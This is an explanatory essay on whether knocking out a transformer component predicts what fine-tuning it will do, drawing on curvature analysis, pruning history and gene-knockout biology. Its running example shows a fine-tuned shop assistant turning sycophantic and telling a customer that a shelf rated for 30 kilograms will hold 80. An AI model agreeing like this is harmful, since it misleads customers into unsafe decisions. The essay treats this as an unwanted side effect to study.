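# Does knocking out one component reveal what fine-tuning it will do?

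## What does it mean to knock out a component, and to fine-tune it?

Ablation means disabling one part of a neural network and comparing its output with that of the intact network. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually to change one particular behaviour. Researchers often use ablation to plan fine-tuning. If disabling a part impairs one behaviour and leaves the others intact, that part looks like a safe place to retrain. Biologists have long reasoned in much the same way from gene knockouts. *Actionable Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a survey of practical uses for research into how language models work internally, follows the same order, first locating the parts behind a behaviour, with ablation as one of the methods, and then steering or improving the model through them.

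Suppose a furniture shop uses an assistant, built on a language model, to answer customers' messages. The assistant gets its facts right but is curt with people who complain, so the shop fine-tunes it on two thousand conversations in which the replies apologise and offer a remedy. Afterwards the assistant apologises well, but it also agrees with customers who are mistaken. When a customer writes that a shelf rated for 30 kilograms will surely hold 80, the assistant says it will.

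The apologies are the target behaviour, which is what the shop set out to change. The retained behaviour is everything the shop hoped to leave as it was, including the correction of wrong load ratings. The new agreeableness is a side effect, an unwanted change in retained behaviour that fine-tuning causes. This side effect is usually called sycophancy, which *Large Language Models*, a 2026 draft chapter of a university textbook, defines as excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. The training data can explain it. The customer was nearly always right in the two thousand conversations, so agreement was nearly always the correct reply. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) warns that a model learns whatever behaviours its training data contain, whether or not anyone intended them.

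### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for large language models. It takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is a vector learned for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more.

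No layer replaces the vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At the end of the network it comes to

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + m_{\ell}\Big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP.

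Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes similarity scores with that token and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". A head that gives "chicken" a high weight when processing "it" brings information about the chicken into the stream for "it".

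The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer) works on one token at a time. It is made of neurons, with 2,048 per layer in the original transformer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. In the simplest version, if the sum is positive, the neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by the sum and adds the result to the stream. If the sum is negative, it adds nothing.

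After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For example, a model with a vocabulary of only four words might read "So long and thanks for" and give "all", "the", "your" and "that" logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

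A component is any part of this machinery that someone can remove or train separately, such as a head, a neuron, a layer or a group of weights. Because the stream is a sum, removing one component's term is a well-defined operation. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't affect one another, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Across layers, however, each later component takes its input from the stream as earlier components have left it, after a normalising step that rescales the whole vector, so changing an early term also changes later ones.

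### Ablation and patching

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, so a researcher who disables a component has to put something in the output's place, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes. There are three common replacements for $a(x)$, the component's output on input $x$.

- Zero ablation replaces $a(x)$ with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of $a$ over some reference set of inputs.
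- Resample ablation replaces it with $a(x')$, the component's output on a different input $x'$.

The researcher leaves the weights alone, lets the later layers recompute with the substitute in place, and records how far performance falls.

Zero is the simplest value to substitute for a component's output, but it is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every input. Later layers were trained with that vector present, so zeroing it puts them in a situation that never arose during training. Some of the resulting damage may come from that unfamiliar situation and have little to do with the head's function.

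Mean and resample ablation keep the network nearer its usual range, but they remove less. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant across them. If the shop's reference set contains only complaints, mean ablation leaves in place whatever a head contributes to all complaints, quite possibly including the signal that the message is a complaint. The head could therefore look harmless to remove, even if it would look essential with a broader reference set.

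The choice of substitute can change the results considerably. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a method for identifying the components behind a given prediction. When the researchers kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros as the substitute and in 3 percent with resampled values. When they ran the more usual test, replacing the identified components and keeping the rest, the result differed by only seven percentage points between substitutes. This evidence suggests that the usual form of ablation is less sensitive to the choice of substitute.

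Ablation code can also be wrong. In GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, each attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads through a shared matrix before adding them to the stream. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the result after this mixing step, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The head-by-head effects from that code had almost no correlation with those from a correct ablation (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

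Activation patching is similar to ablation, but the researcher replaces a value with one from a second, carefully matched run instead of removing it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its internal values, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the saved values written over the new one. If the model now leans towards "Paris", the component that produced that value carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching does not pick out the components that deal with English grammar, or with the fact that the sentence is about a place, because both prompts share those features.

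Researchers can also use patching to try to repair a behaviour. They run the model on a corrupted prompt, on which it fails, and restore a component's value from the clean run. This tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back, while ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. (Patching a corrupted value into a clean run is also called resample ablation.) Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines it with "Peace". Corrupting the head breaks the completion, but restoring the head alone does not bring it back, because the information about "Peace" is still missing.

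*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) calculates the difference between patching and ablating a component in an idealised network whose components add without influencing each other. Let $c(x)$ be what a component contributes, on input $x$, to the score that decides the answer. Patching its value from input A into a run on input B changes the score by $c(A) - c(B)$, while ablating (deleting) it on B changes the score by $-c(B)$. A head that adds 5 on both inputs therefore has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −5. A head that adds 5 on A and 0 on B has a patching effect of 5 and an ablation effect of 0 on B. Neither effect bounds the other, so a claim that a component "matters" is incomplete without the operation used to test it.

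### Fine-tuning some of the weights

Ablation and patching leave the trained weights as they were, or at most delete some of them. Fine-tuning gives them new values. Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. For a single token the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "all" in the toy example above, the loss is $-\log 0.44$, or about 0.82. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. One gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

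$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, a small positive number. Fine-tuning repeats this step over and over on the new data.

In restricted fine-tuning, the engineer updates only a chosen subset of weights, such as those of one head, and freezes the rest. A popular variant called LoRA freezes all the original weights and trains a few small new matrices alongside them, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Engineers restrict fine-tuning partly to reduce cost and partly to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when new training overwrites it. *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026), a course lecture, lists freezing as one guard against forgetting, along with lower learning rates, shorter training, and mixing old data with the new.

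Freezing a component fixes its weights but not its behaviour. Suppose the shop trains only head 4 of layer 9. The layers above the ninth keep their weights, but on any message where the retrained head's output has changed, including messages about shelves, they receive a different stream and so produce different outputs. The gradient does nothing to prevent this, because the loss covers only the fine-tuning conversations. If no one in those conversations misstates a load rating, a step that ruins the model's answers about load ratings does not increase the loss.

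### The inference and its three predictions

The inference under test is that if removing a component harms only one behavior, retraining it will change only that behavior. In the shop's case, an engineer ablates heads one at a time and finds that removing head 4 of layer 9 makes replies to complaints worse while all other test scores hold steady. The engineer concludes that the shop can safely retrain that head.

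Even the premise that an ablation harms only X is hard to establish, because it is a claim about everything that is not X, and the engineer has tested only a few of those things. Huang tested a modest version of the claim on a task in which GPT-2 small had to repeat the last word of a four-word sequence. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for heads drawn at random. This showed a real effect on the task, but it was much less clear that the effect was specific to it. When Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to simple addition, the extra harm to copying was not reliably distinguishable from what random heads showed ($p = 0.078$, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). A smaller model, DistilGPT2, did pass the same test. GPT-2 small gets none of the additions right even before ablation, so its accuracy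 cannot fall, and measuring accuracy alone would have shown no harm to arithmetic from any ablation.

Even if the premise is true, the conclusion combines three predictions, and a knockout could be a good guide to one of them but a poor guide to another.

One question is efficacy, or whether training this component can produce the target behaviour. The ablation showed that replies to complaints get worse without the head, but it did not show that some setting of its weights would produce good apologies. The head may only pass along the signal that a customer is unhappy, while other parts of the model determine the wording of the reply.

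Another concerns side effects, meaning what else changes when the component does. The shop cares most about these, but they have to be judged together with efficacy, because a training run that changes nothing has no side effects. A fair way to compare two components is to hold the improvement in apologies equal and measure which run did more damage to the answers about shelves.

The final question is whether the fix will last. The shop will fine-tune its assistant again in the spring, on a new catalogue, and the curt replies may come back. An ablation describes the network at one moment and involves no training, so it is not obvious why it should help predict what later training will undo.

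There are four general reasons to doubt that knocking out a component reveals what fine-tuning it will do. First, components can be redundant. When either of two components is enough for a function, ablating one of them shows little harm. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies backup heads that become important only after others are gone. Second, components interact, so the joint effect of removing two of them can differ from the sum of the separate effects, and single ablations can't measure that difference. Third, removing a function is different from altering it, since a retrained head still adds something to the residual stream, possibly something it never added before. Fourth, functions may move during training, so a map of the network made before fine-tuning could be wrong by the end.

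## Can two components look alike under ablation and differ under fine-tuning?

Yes, and a model with two numbers can show how. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of two components, both equal to 1. The target behaviour is $t = a + b$, and the retained behaviour is $r = \max(2, a)$. An engineer wants to raise $t$ from 2 to 4 while keeping $r$ at 2.

| Operation | $a$ | $b$ | $t$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
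| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablate $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Train $a$ alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Train $b$ alone | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Ablating either component lowers $t$ by 1 and leaves $r$ unchanged, so their scores are identical. But training $a$ alone raises $r$ to 3 as a side effect, while training $b$ alone does not. Removing both components gives $t = 0$ and $r = 2$, which is also symmetric in $a$ and $b$, so no method that uses only zero ablations can tell them apart, even one that measures interactions.

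Transformers often compute functions like this maximum. $\max(2, a)$ is 2 plus any excess of $a$ over 2, and a neuron that adds nothing until its input passes a threshold computes that excess. In the furniture shop's assistant, $a$ could be the output of a head that signals how upset a customer is, feeding a neuron that pushes the reply towards agreement. At the head's usual strength, the neuron adds nothing. Removing the head only lowers the signal, so the neuron stays off. Fine-tuning the head for warmer apologies raises the signal past the threshold, and the assistant starts to agree that the shelf will hold 80 kilograms.

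The engineer would have done better to train both components. With $b$ frozen, $a$ had to make the whole change. If both had been trained, gradient descent would have raised them equally, to $a = b = 2$, and $r$ would have stayed at 2.

Ablation can also wrongly suggest that fine-tuning a component is risky. Suppose $r = \min(a, 1)$ instead. Ablating $a$ lowers $r$ from 1 to 0, so an engineer relying on ablation would avoid training $a$. But training $a$ up to 3 leaves $r$ at 1. Training would reduce $r$ only if it lowered $a$ below 1, as when lowering $a$ to 0.5 halves $r$.

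Two components with the same ablation effect can also differ in efficacy. If $t = \min(a, 1) + b$ and both $a$ and $b$ start at 1, ablating either component lowers $t$ by 1, but increasing $a$ through training will not raise $t$, while increasing $b$ will.

### Deletion and training as two directions

These examples depend on thresholds, but the problem is more general. Let $L$ be the loss on the retained behaviour, or retained loss for short. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$, a Taylor expansion gives

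$$L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves when weight $i$ moves alone. The off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much moving weight $j$ changes the slope for weight $i$. The term $\delta^\top H \delta$ is the sum of $H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$ over all $i$ and $j$.

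At a minimum of $L$ the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains. Zeroing a component's weights $w$ is a change of $-w$, and fine-tuning changes the same weights by some other amount $d$. The damage is therefore

$$\text{ablation: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^\top H w, \qquad \text{fine-tuning: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H d .$$

Both formulas use the same curvature, but in different directions. Take a component with two weights, $w = (1, 0)$, and let $H$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 4. Ablation does no damage, while a training change of $d = (0, 1)$ does damage of 2. The retained loss is very sensitive to the second weight, but ablation doesn't change that weight because it is already zero.

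LoRA fine-tunes a model by training an adapter made of two added matrices, one of which normally starts at zero so that the adapted model begins identical to the original. Ablating the adapter before training then has no effect on behaviour, yet every change that fine-tuning makes, wanted or unwanted, comes through the adapter.

Ablation tests a single direction, the straight line from the current weights to zero. One attention head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights, and training can move them in any combination. If ablating the head does a lot of damage, the loss must be steep in at least one direction, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. But the loss could be steep or flat in the other directions even when ablation does little damage.

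Layers can differ greatly in curvature along their steepest direction. In *Layers Matter*, Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) study continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. They write forgetting as $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$ and measure each layer's sensitivity by the curvature along its steepest direction. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, that curvature was 3,167 in an early stage and 23.5 in the final layer. A change along the steepest direction in the early stage could therefore cause about 135 times as much forgetting as a change of the same size along the steepest direction in the final layer.

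### When ablation does reveal the curvature

With a single weight there is only one line to move along, and ablation becomes informative. Removing a weight $w$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is its curvature, so the engineer can solve for $h$. Changing the weight by $d$ then costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2 = (\text{ablation damage}) \times \left(\frac{d}{w}\right)^2 .$$

If a weight is 0.5 and deleting it raises the retained loss by 0.02, then moving the weight by 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.0008, and moving it by 1 should raise the loss by 0.08.

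The rule extends to a whole component if training only scales it, so that $d = cw$ for some number $c$. Strengthening the component by 10 percent should cause 1 percent of the ablation damage, and doubling it should do as much damage as removing it. A knockout is thus a reasonable guide to slightly strengthening or weakening a component, but a much poorer guide to training it to do something new, which moves its weights in a different direction.

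### Interactions between weights

Single ablations also miss the off-diagonal entries. Consider two weights, both equal to 1, with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5. Deleting both raises it by 1.9, which is 0.9 more than the sum, and the off-diagonal entry accounts for all of the excess. If the engineer deletes one weight and lets the other adjust, the remaining weight moves from 1 to 1.9 and the loss rises by only 0.095. So deleting the same weight raises the loss by 0.5 if the other weight stays fixed, 1.4 if the other is already deleted, and 0.095 if the other can adjust.

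For fine-tuning, the signs of the weight changes matter too. Fine-tuning that raises both weights by 0.5 increases the loss by 0.475, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.5 increases it by 0.025. The first increase is 19 times the second, but the single-ablation scores predict 0.25 for both.

### From Optimal Brain Damage to elastic weight consolidation

Researchers have known about these terms for decades, mainly through pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) used the expansion to prune a network that read handwritten digits. The network had 2,578 adjustable parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. That was too many to be practical, so the paper kept only the diagonal. It gave each weight $u$ a "saliency" of $\tfrac{1}{2}hu^2$ and predicted the damage from deleting many weights by adding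 up their saliencies.

The prediction held for about 800 deletions, or 30 percent of the parameters. Beyond that, the actual damage exceeded the prediction. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to off-diagonal terms, which matter more as the number of deleted weights grows, and to terms beyond the quadratic, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the full Hessian. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and adjusts all the others to make up for it. The cost of deleting weight $q$ is then

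$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian. This is the formula that gives 0.095 in the example above. The Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they examined.

They also showed that retraining can fail to repair a bad deletion. They trained a nine-weight network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Optimal Brain Damage deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining never brought the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest, and had no error. Optimal Brain Damage, which uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, also picked correctly from some starting points, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the full Hessian, did so every time.

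Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, applies the same mathematics to training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, EWC adds a penalty to the new loss:

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is weight $i$ after task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight $i$, and it estimates curvature. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that task A depends on more.

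EWC estimates how much the loss rises when a weight changes, whereas Optimal Brain Damage estimates how much it rises when the weight is deleted, and the two can rank weights very differently. Suppose a weight is 0.01 and its curvature is 100. Deleting it raises the loss by only 0.005, so it looks expendable. Changing it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, so EWC would penalize that change heavily. EWC's estimate is better for predicting side effects, but it still treats weights as though they didn't interact.

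### How much do the off-diagonal terms matter in practice?

According to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the pruning method Wanda uses a diagonal approximation to the error that pruning causes, while SparseGPT approximates the full second-order error.

*CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that interactions matter. The researchers pruned attention heads and groups of MLP neurons from language models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that 87 of 768 units had low single-ablation scores but interacted strongly with other units. In five models, they compared removing such units with removing weakly interacting units matched for single-ablation score, type and size. Removing the strongly interacting units did more damage in 19 of 20 groups of tests, by up to 23.7 percentage points. Because the sets were matched on single-ablation scores, those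 scores could not have predicted such large differences.

They also compared pruning with and without the interaction terms. Including them lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.3 when they pruned 20 percent of the model and by 9.3 when they pruned 30 percent. This fits *Optimal Brain Damage*, where the diagonal prediction failed only after many deletions. But the gain in average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks fell from 2.0 points at 20 percent pruning to 1.4 points at 30 percent.

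Gong and colleagues estimated the interactions from single ablations by recording how each one changed the scores for every possible next word, then comparing those patterns between units. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this took 768 ablations instead of the 294,528 needed to ablate every pair. Some of what single ablations miss is therefore lost only when a researcher reduces each result to one number. However, the estimated interactions describe the effects of deleting units together, not the effects of training.

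Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, did include fine-tuning. They estimated curvature across layers in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Then they damaged pairs of layer types, either by rounding weights to 4 bits or by setting half of them to zero, and subtracted the effects of damaging each type alone from the effect of damaging both. Among pairs of one attention and one MLP layer type, the remaining effect was largest for those that included the value projection, the matrix that determines what information an attention head passes on. They had identified the same pairs from their curvature estimates.

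Yusupov and colleagues next damaged all the MLP layers and fine-tuned one type of attention matrix at a time to repair the model. Training the value projection recovered the most performance, while training the query or key projections, which set the attention weights, recovered little. They attribute this to the strong coupling between the value projection and the MLP. But when they zeroed half the weights in one layer type at a time, zeroing those in the value projection also did the most damage for its size in all four models. A simple knockout score would have ranked the same matrix first, so this experiment can't show that the prediction worked because of the interaction terms.

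*Neural Weight Compression for Language Models* (2025), however, found the Hessian's diagonal sufficient for training compression models, and often better than a measure that uses more of the Hessian. Its explanation is that language models have a few input features with unusually large values, which make the corresponding diagonal entries dominate.

The kind of change may also matter. If errors in different weights are independent and average to zero, their off-diagonal contributions cancel on average and the diagonal gives the right expected damage. Rounding errors somewhat fit these conditions, although Yusupov and colleagues found interactions even with rounding. Gradient descent moves many weights together to reduce one loss, so its changes don't fit them. A diagonal estimate that works for compression could therefore fail for fine-tuning.

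*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) provides a way to check. It divides the overall size of the off-diagonal entries by the size of the whole matrix to get a ratio $\rho$, and shows that dropping them causes an error of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\lVert H\rVert_F\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H$. For the two-weight matrix above, $\rho$ is about 0.67, which is a clear warning against using the diagonal.

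De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, compared the diagonal of the Fisher matrix with the full matrix in a network small enough to compute both, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the diagonal scored only about 0.09. They then trained the network on a second task with several methods, all timed to reach 90 percent accuracy on it after the same number of steps. Plain training forgot the most and EWC forgot less, and in general a method forgot less the better its curvature estimate matched the full matrix. Holding the gain on the new task equal makes this a fair test of side effects, but the network was tiny and the task was recognising digits.

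Moser and colleagues prove that two layers with the same average diagonal can differ in their steepest curvature by a factor as large as the layer's width. EWC, which uses only the diagonal, would treat the two layers alike. However, their analysis assumes that different layers don't interact, and Yusupov and colleagues found such interactions in language models.

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use curvature to steer training. They estimate the directions in weight space where curvature is high for a model's general capabilities, accounting for interactions between weights in the same layer, and remove the part of each update that lies along those directions. On language models including LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the edits succeeded at a high rate and general capabilities fell by less than 1 percent on average. The same component can apparently be safe to train in some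 directions and unsafe in others, so no single safety score could describe it.

### Large changes

All of this relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the starting weights. In the first toy model, the function $\max(2, a)$ is flat at $a = 1$, so its slope and curvature are both zero and the quadratic formula predicts no damage from any change to $a$. But damage begins at $a = 2$, and nothing measured at $a = 1$ indicates this.

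Yusupov and colleagues found a real case in the output projection, the matrix that writes a head's result into the residual stream. Its estimated curvature was low in all four models, but damaging it along with MLP layers hurt the models noticeably. They suspect that the damage disturbed a few very large residual-stream values that the MLP layers rely on, and that this effect was too abrupt for a local estimate to detect.

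The formula can also overestimate the loss from fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared the quadratic prediction with the loss after actual fine-tuning runs. The prediction was accurate at low learning rates, but at higher rates it was usually too high, and the error grew as the rate increased.

Another problem is that developers seldom train language models all the way to a minimum, as Ikram and colleagues point out, so the gradient term $g^\top\delta$ does not vanish. It contributes $-g^\top w$ to an ablation and $g^\top d$ to fine-tuning, and these two terms can have opposite signs. The curvature also changes as the weights move. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is why accuracy on the old task fell further with a full Fisher matrix, computed once and kept fixed, than with their method, which in effect updates its estimate during training.

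Fine-tuning can go far beyond the reliable range, though how far depends on the run. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tested an even simpler approximation, which uses only slopes, on six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The approximation predicted very well how small weight changes would affect a model's preference for correct answers, with correlations of at least 0.974. But five predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data. Making the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, forget a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which the researchers had validated the approximation.

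## Why do many gene knockouts have little visible effect?

For decades, biologists have knocked out genes one at a time, changing a gene's DNA so that it permanently stops working. Their results give a good idea of how well one can infer what a part does from the effects of removing it. Often the organism still looks normal. Another gene may do the same job, or the cell may reach the same result by a different route. The organism may need the gene only in conditions that nobody has tested. In some animals, the damaged gene makes related genes more active, which can then compensate for its loss.

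Most genes are instructions for making a protein. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), and ribosomes use the mRNA to build the protein. A knockdown leaves the DNA unchanged and temporarily reduces the gene's product, usually by blocking or destroying its mRNA. Biologists have often found that this partial loss does more harm than the complete loss caused by a knockout.

### The record in yeast and zebrafish

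The fullest record comes from baker's yeast. *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever, Chu and colleagues, 2002) reported on 5,916 gene deletions, about 96 percent of those attempted, with one gene missing from each strain. Only 1,105 of the genes, or 18.7 percent, were essential, meaning that yeast could not grow without them on a rich medium containing glucose. About 15 percent of the surviving strains grew slowly. The remaining deletions, roughly two thirds of the total, had no measured effect on growth in that medium.

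Deletions can also affect traits other than growth. When the researchers looked at 4,401 of the surviving strains under a microscope, 673 had an altered shape or size. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (1999) reported on an earlier round of deletions and found a similar share of essential genes, 17 percent of 2,026. But it found growth defects in 40 percent of the strains, possibly in part because they were grown in a minimal medium as well as a rich one.

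Studies of mutant zebrafish gave biologists reason to doubt some older results, many of which came from knockdowns with morpholinos, short synthetic strands that bind to an mRNA and can block its translation into protein. After gene-editing enzymes made targeted knockouts practical, Kok, Shin and colleagues made mutants in more than 20 genes (*Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, 2015). Only a small proportion of the mutations caused defects in embryos, and the mutants for ten of the genes lacked the defects reported in published knockdowns. The team also compared published knockdowns with a separate collection of mutants from the Sanger Zebrafish Mutation Project, and about 80 percent of the knockdown defects did not appear in the mutants.

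The 80 percent is a share of reported knockdown defects, so it doesn't measure how many zebrafish genes are dispensable. It could mean that knockdowns often cause damage unrelated to the target gene, or that mutants often compensate for its loss.

### Untested conditions

Yeast in a laboratory flask has plenty of food and few threats, so many of its genes make little difference to its growth. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) tested the deletion strains under chemical and environmental stress and found that 97 percent of the deletions had a measurable effect on growth in at least one condition. That doesn't make 97 percent of yeast genes essential in the usual sense, because a measurable effect can be small and each extra condition gives a deletion another chance to show one. Still, most genes that look dispensable in rich medium are apparently useful in other conditions. Likewise,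 a head that looks dispensable in all of the furniture shop's tests could matter for messages that the tests left out.

Giaever and colleagues had already seen this with only six altered conditions. They found 62 deletions that made yeast unusually sensitive to salt, 47 of them in genes that two earlier genome-wide searches had not linked to salt. Of the 128 deletions that made yeast sensitive to alkaline conditions, 100 were specific to that stress. Even for growth on the sugar galactose, one of the best-studied processes in yeast, they found ten genes nobody had known were involved. The strains they tested individually grew at 44 to 91 percent of the normal rate.

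Looking for genes that become more active in a given condition might be easier, but it is a poor way to find the ones the cell needs. In galactose, fewer than 7 percent of the genes whose mRNA rose significantly were also necessary for the best growth there. In sorbitol, which puts cells under osmotic stress, the figure was 0.34 percent.

### Duplicate genes and other routes

Genes are sometimes duplicated during evolution, and the two copies, known as paralogs, may keep overlapping functions. Deleting one then does little harm as long as the other can do its work. In the yeast collection, 8.5 percent of non-essential genes had a close relative elsewhere in the genome, compared with 1 percent of essential genes. Duplicates evidently protect yeast against some deletions, but by this measure more than 90 percent of the non-essential genes had no close relative to take over.

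The collection slightly underrepresents duplicate genes, because Giaever and colleagues left out 96 genes that were too similar to others to delete individually. These included the genes for the main pumps that remove sodium from the cell. But 96 genes is far too few to account for thousands of harmless deletions.

A duplicate gene does not always protect against a knockout, even when it can do the missing gene's job. Zebrafish have two versions of a muscle gene, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. According to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, a 2019 review, artificially raising *smyd1a* expression rescues fish that lack *smyd1b* from muscle disease. Without this intervention, the mutants do not raise *smyd1a* expression, and they develop the disease.

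Cells can also adjust the wider network of reactions and signals that involved the missing protein. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) gives the example of RPL22, a mouse ribosomal protein that normally limits production of its own paralog. Without the *Rpl22* gene, mice make more of the paralog, and their protein synthesis is normal. In fast-growing organisms such as yeast, new mutations in other genes can also repair some of the damage, so a strain that looks healthy may have changed genetically since the deletion.

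A knockdown can help identify this kind of brake. Loss of the protein triggers the response, so lowering the protein by any method should increase the paralog. El-Brolosy and Stainier report this pattern for the human gene *RBL2*, whose relative RBL1 increases after both knockouts and knockdowns.

### Synthetic lethality

Biologists delete two genes at once to find pairs in which one can compensate for the loss of the other. Two deletions are synthetically lethal if the organism survives either one alone but not both together.

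Weaker interactions need a calculation. Let fitness be a strain's growth rate divided by the normal rate. Suppose deleting gene A gives a fitness of 0.9 and deleting gene B gives 0.8. If the two deletions act independently, the second should slow growth by the same fraction whether or not the first is present, so the double mutant should have a fitness of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The interaction is the difference between the actual and expected values:

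$$\varepsilon = f_{AB} - f_A f_B .$$

If the double mutant dies, $\varepsilon = 0 - 0.72 = -0.72$. If its fitness is 0.3, $\varepsilon$ is −0.42, which biologists call a negative interaction, or synthetic sickness. If its fitness is 0.8, the same as when only B is missing, $\varepsilon$ is +0.08. This can happen when both genes belong to one pathway and deleting B has already shut that pathway down.

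Taking logarithms turns the expected product into a sum, so $\varepsilon$ plays much the same role here as the off-diagonal terms did for pairs of weights. We could instead add the two losses of 0.1 and 0.2, which would predict a fitness of 0.70 rather than 0.72, so whether a very small interaction appears may depend on the rule. Synthetic lethality between two genes that are each harmless to delete appears under both rules, since both predict a fitness of 1 and the actual fitness is 0.

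In 2001, Tong, Evangelista and colleagues introduced a systematic way to find such pairs. They crossed a yeast strain carrying one mutation with an array of about 4,700 deletion strains and looked for double mutants that could not survive. Costanzo and colleagues later extended this approach to 5.4 million gene pairs in *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell* (2010). For *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), they built more than 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, none of which could have been identified from the single deletions alone.

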